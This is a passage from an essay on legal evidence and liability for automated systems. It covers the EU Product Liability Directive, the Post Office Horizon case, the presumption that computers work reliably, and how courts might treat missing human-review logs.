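Companies can also make these rights hard to use. In December 2023, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2023) found that Uber's drivers had to go through too many steps in the app to reach the access request form. People who do get their data can combine it. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from a writ against Uber over its automated pay and ride allocation systems, includes an estimate based on ride data from access requests. According to the foundation's economists, these systems lowered hourly earnings for 48% of the drivers in the Dutch dataset, but no court has tested that figure. A group of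 rejected applicants could similarly compare their rankings and review times.

### Withheld evidence under the Product Liability Directive

The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, has a stronger rule on missing evidence. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Discrimination and purely financial loss aren't enough by themselves, so the woman couldn't claim just for losing an interview because of the software.

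Suppose hospital software recommends ten times the right dose of insulin, a nurse confirms it and the patient is injured. The patient can sue the software's manufacturer without proving negligence. In principle, he must prove that the software was defective, that he suffered damage and that the defect caused it. But once he has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it has, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court must protect trade secrets, and may require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters when a log is full of status codes.

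If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The same applies if the patient shows that the product breached mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent this kind of harm. According to one of the directive's recitals, a product can breach them by lacking legally required logging functions. A vendor could therefore lose a damages case for ignoring Article 12 of the AI Act, once that article applies. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the patient shows that they are likely but would find them excessively difficult to prove, mainly because of technical complexity. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

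The defendant has to disclose only evidence "at its disposal", so a manufacturer that deleted its logs on schedule can argue that it has withheld nothing. The directive also does not require the hospital to disclose the nurse's review entries, because the hospital is not the defendant, but national procedural law may require this.

The periods for bringing a claim are far longer than the minimum retention period for logs. The patient has three years to sue from the day he knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The manufacturer's liability normally ends ten years after it put the product on the market, or 25 years if an injury appeared too late for the patient to sue within ten.

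The nurse's confirmation also gives the manufacturer little protection against the patient's claim, because the manufacturer still owes full compensation if the defect and a third party's mistake together caused the injury. Evidence of a careless review would matter mainly in a later dispute between the manufacturer and the hospital over who ultimately pays.

### The Post Office and its Horizon system

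A court can also make the opposite mistake and trust a record that is wrong. From around 2000, the British Post Office used Fujitsu's Horizon accounting system in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the subpostmaster, the self-employed person running the branch, responsible. It prosecuted about 700 people for theft, false accounting or fraud, and sued others.

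Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, was one of the people the Post Office sued. Horizon showed a shortfall of about £25,000, which he blamed on the system. In 2007, a judge held that the accounts he had signed were binding unless he could prove them wrong. He had no lawyer and no access to Fujitsu's technical records, so he lost and had to pay the shortfall and about £321,000 in costs.

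A recorded confirmation, such as Castleton's signature, may not reflect real agreement. Subpostmasters had to accept Horizon's figures to continue trading, and the screen gave them no option to dispute a shortfall. The accounts therefore appeared to show that they had considered and agreed to the figures, when they may have had no real choice. The same could happen to a recruiter whose software offers only a "confirm" button.

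In December 2019, in a case brought by Alan Bates and more than 500 others, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, had created false shortfalls. Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely, sometimes making a transaction appear to come from the subpostmaster. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors that would have helped the subpostmasters who were prosecuted, but the Post Office resisted disclosing it. In 2021, the Court of Appeal overturned 39 subpostmasters' convictions, and in 2024 Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute.

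A tamper-evident log would have made some of the remote changes easier to discover, but it would not have corrected the bugs.

### The presumption that computers work

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to show that a computer had been operating properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament repealed it on the advice of the Law Commission, which considered the requirement a burden with little benefit. The older common-law presumption for machines such as clocks and traffic lights then applied to computers too.

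In theory, the presumption that a system was reliable is weak, because the prosecution has to prove reliability once a defendant produces some evidence of a fault. But the organisation that runs the system usually holds that evidence, and a subpostmaster had little chance of finding a bug in software he was not allowed to inspect.

The presumption also rests on confusing the probability that the software is right about a branch with the probability that a shortfall it reports is real. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 branches use an accounting system. In one month, five have a shortfall because someone stole money, and the software reports a false shortfall in another five. The software is right about 99.95% of branches, yet half of the shortfalls it reports are false. A court that hears only that the system is very reliable would probably convict all ten people. The same problem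 arises when an employer uses an audit trail against a recruiter, because she will end up in a dispute precisely when the record is unusual.

Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing the presumption in criminal cases. Its paper distinguished evidence that software generates from material that a device merely captures, such as text messages and photographs. This distinction is sensible because requiring an expert for every text message would slow down thousands of trials. No replacement appears to have become law since. In 2020, Paul Marshall, a barrister who represented some of the subpostmasters, and colleagues proposed that an organisation relying on computer records should first disclose its known errors, security audits and history of changes. This would be fairly easy for an honest organisation that already keeps those documents, and it would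 have helped Castleton.

EU law has a narrower presumption for qualified electronic timestamps. A court presumes that the date and time are accurate and that nobody has altered the data since, but not that the data were true, which is the right limit for an oversight log.

### Whether missing logs should count against the organisation

The argument for holding a missing log against the employer is that only the employer could have kept it. The woman didn't choose the software, its settings or the retention period. An employer that isn't harmed by gaps also has a reason to log little and delete early. The late discovery of Tesla's crash data in *Benavides* shows why a court shouldn't readily accept a claim that evidence no longer exists.

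The opposing argument is that companies will respond by keeping everything, including screen recordings of their recruiters and years of applicants' data, in case a court asks for them, despite the GDPR's limits on storage. A large bank can afford to store and search these records, but a firm with twelve employees may lose a log because nobody noticed that a disk was full. It would then lose its case even though its recruiter had read every CV.

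How much a missing entry proves depends on how likely it is that a real review would have left one:

odds of no review, after = odds before × P(entry missing | no review) / P(entry missing | review)

Suppose the system never creates an entry without a review, and loses 2% of the entries it creates. A missing entry then makes the odds that nobody reviewed the application 50 times higher. If review and no review were equally likely beforehand, the probability of no review is now about 98%. But if the employer deleted all of that month's entries on schedule, the entry would be missing whether or not anyone reviewed the application, so its absence doesn't change the odds.

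If courts judged on probability alone, then, an employer would do best to delete everything quickly. Courts need a rule that removes this advantage without punishing every gap in the records. American federal courts may presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable only if a party destroyed it with the intent to keep it from the other side. This protects firms that lose records through carelessness, but intent is hard to prove, and the rule doesn't cover a company that never switched logging on, because it has destroyed no records.

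It seems better to separate the burden of proof from any penalty. An employer that claims a recruiter made the decision should have to prove it, whatever its size and the reason for the gap in the record. If it can't, the court should proceed as if the review had not taken place, which is roughly what happened to Uber. A dated entry naming the reviewer, the material she opened and her decision would often be enough, and a small firm could support it with her testimony or an email from the same day.

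A court should go further and presume that the missing log was unfavourable only if the employer broke a duty to keep it, or let it expire after learning of the complaint. Even then, the presumption should cover only what the log could have shown. A missing review entry is a reason to conclude that nobody reviewed the application, but not by itself that the ranking was discriminatory, because the entry would not have shown whether it was.

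The small-firm objection is strongest where the vendor caused the gap in the record. If the ranking software never offered a log of reviews, a small employer couldn't have created one without building its own system. The employer should still have to prove its claim about the recruiter, but it has a good argument that the vendor should bear part of the cost of losing. Whether it can recover that cost will usually depend on the software contract.
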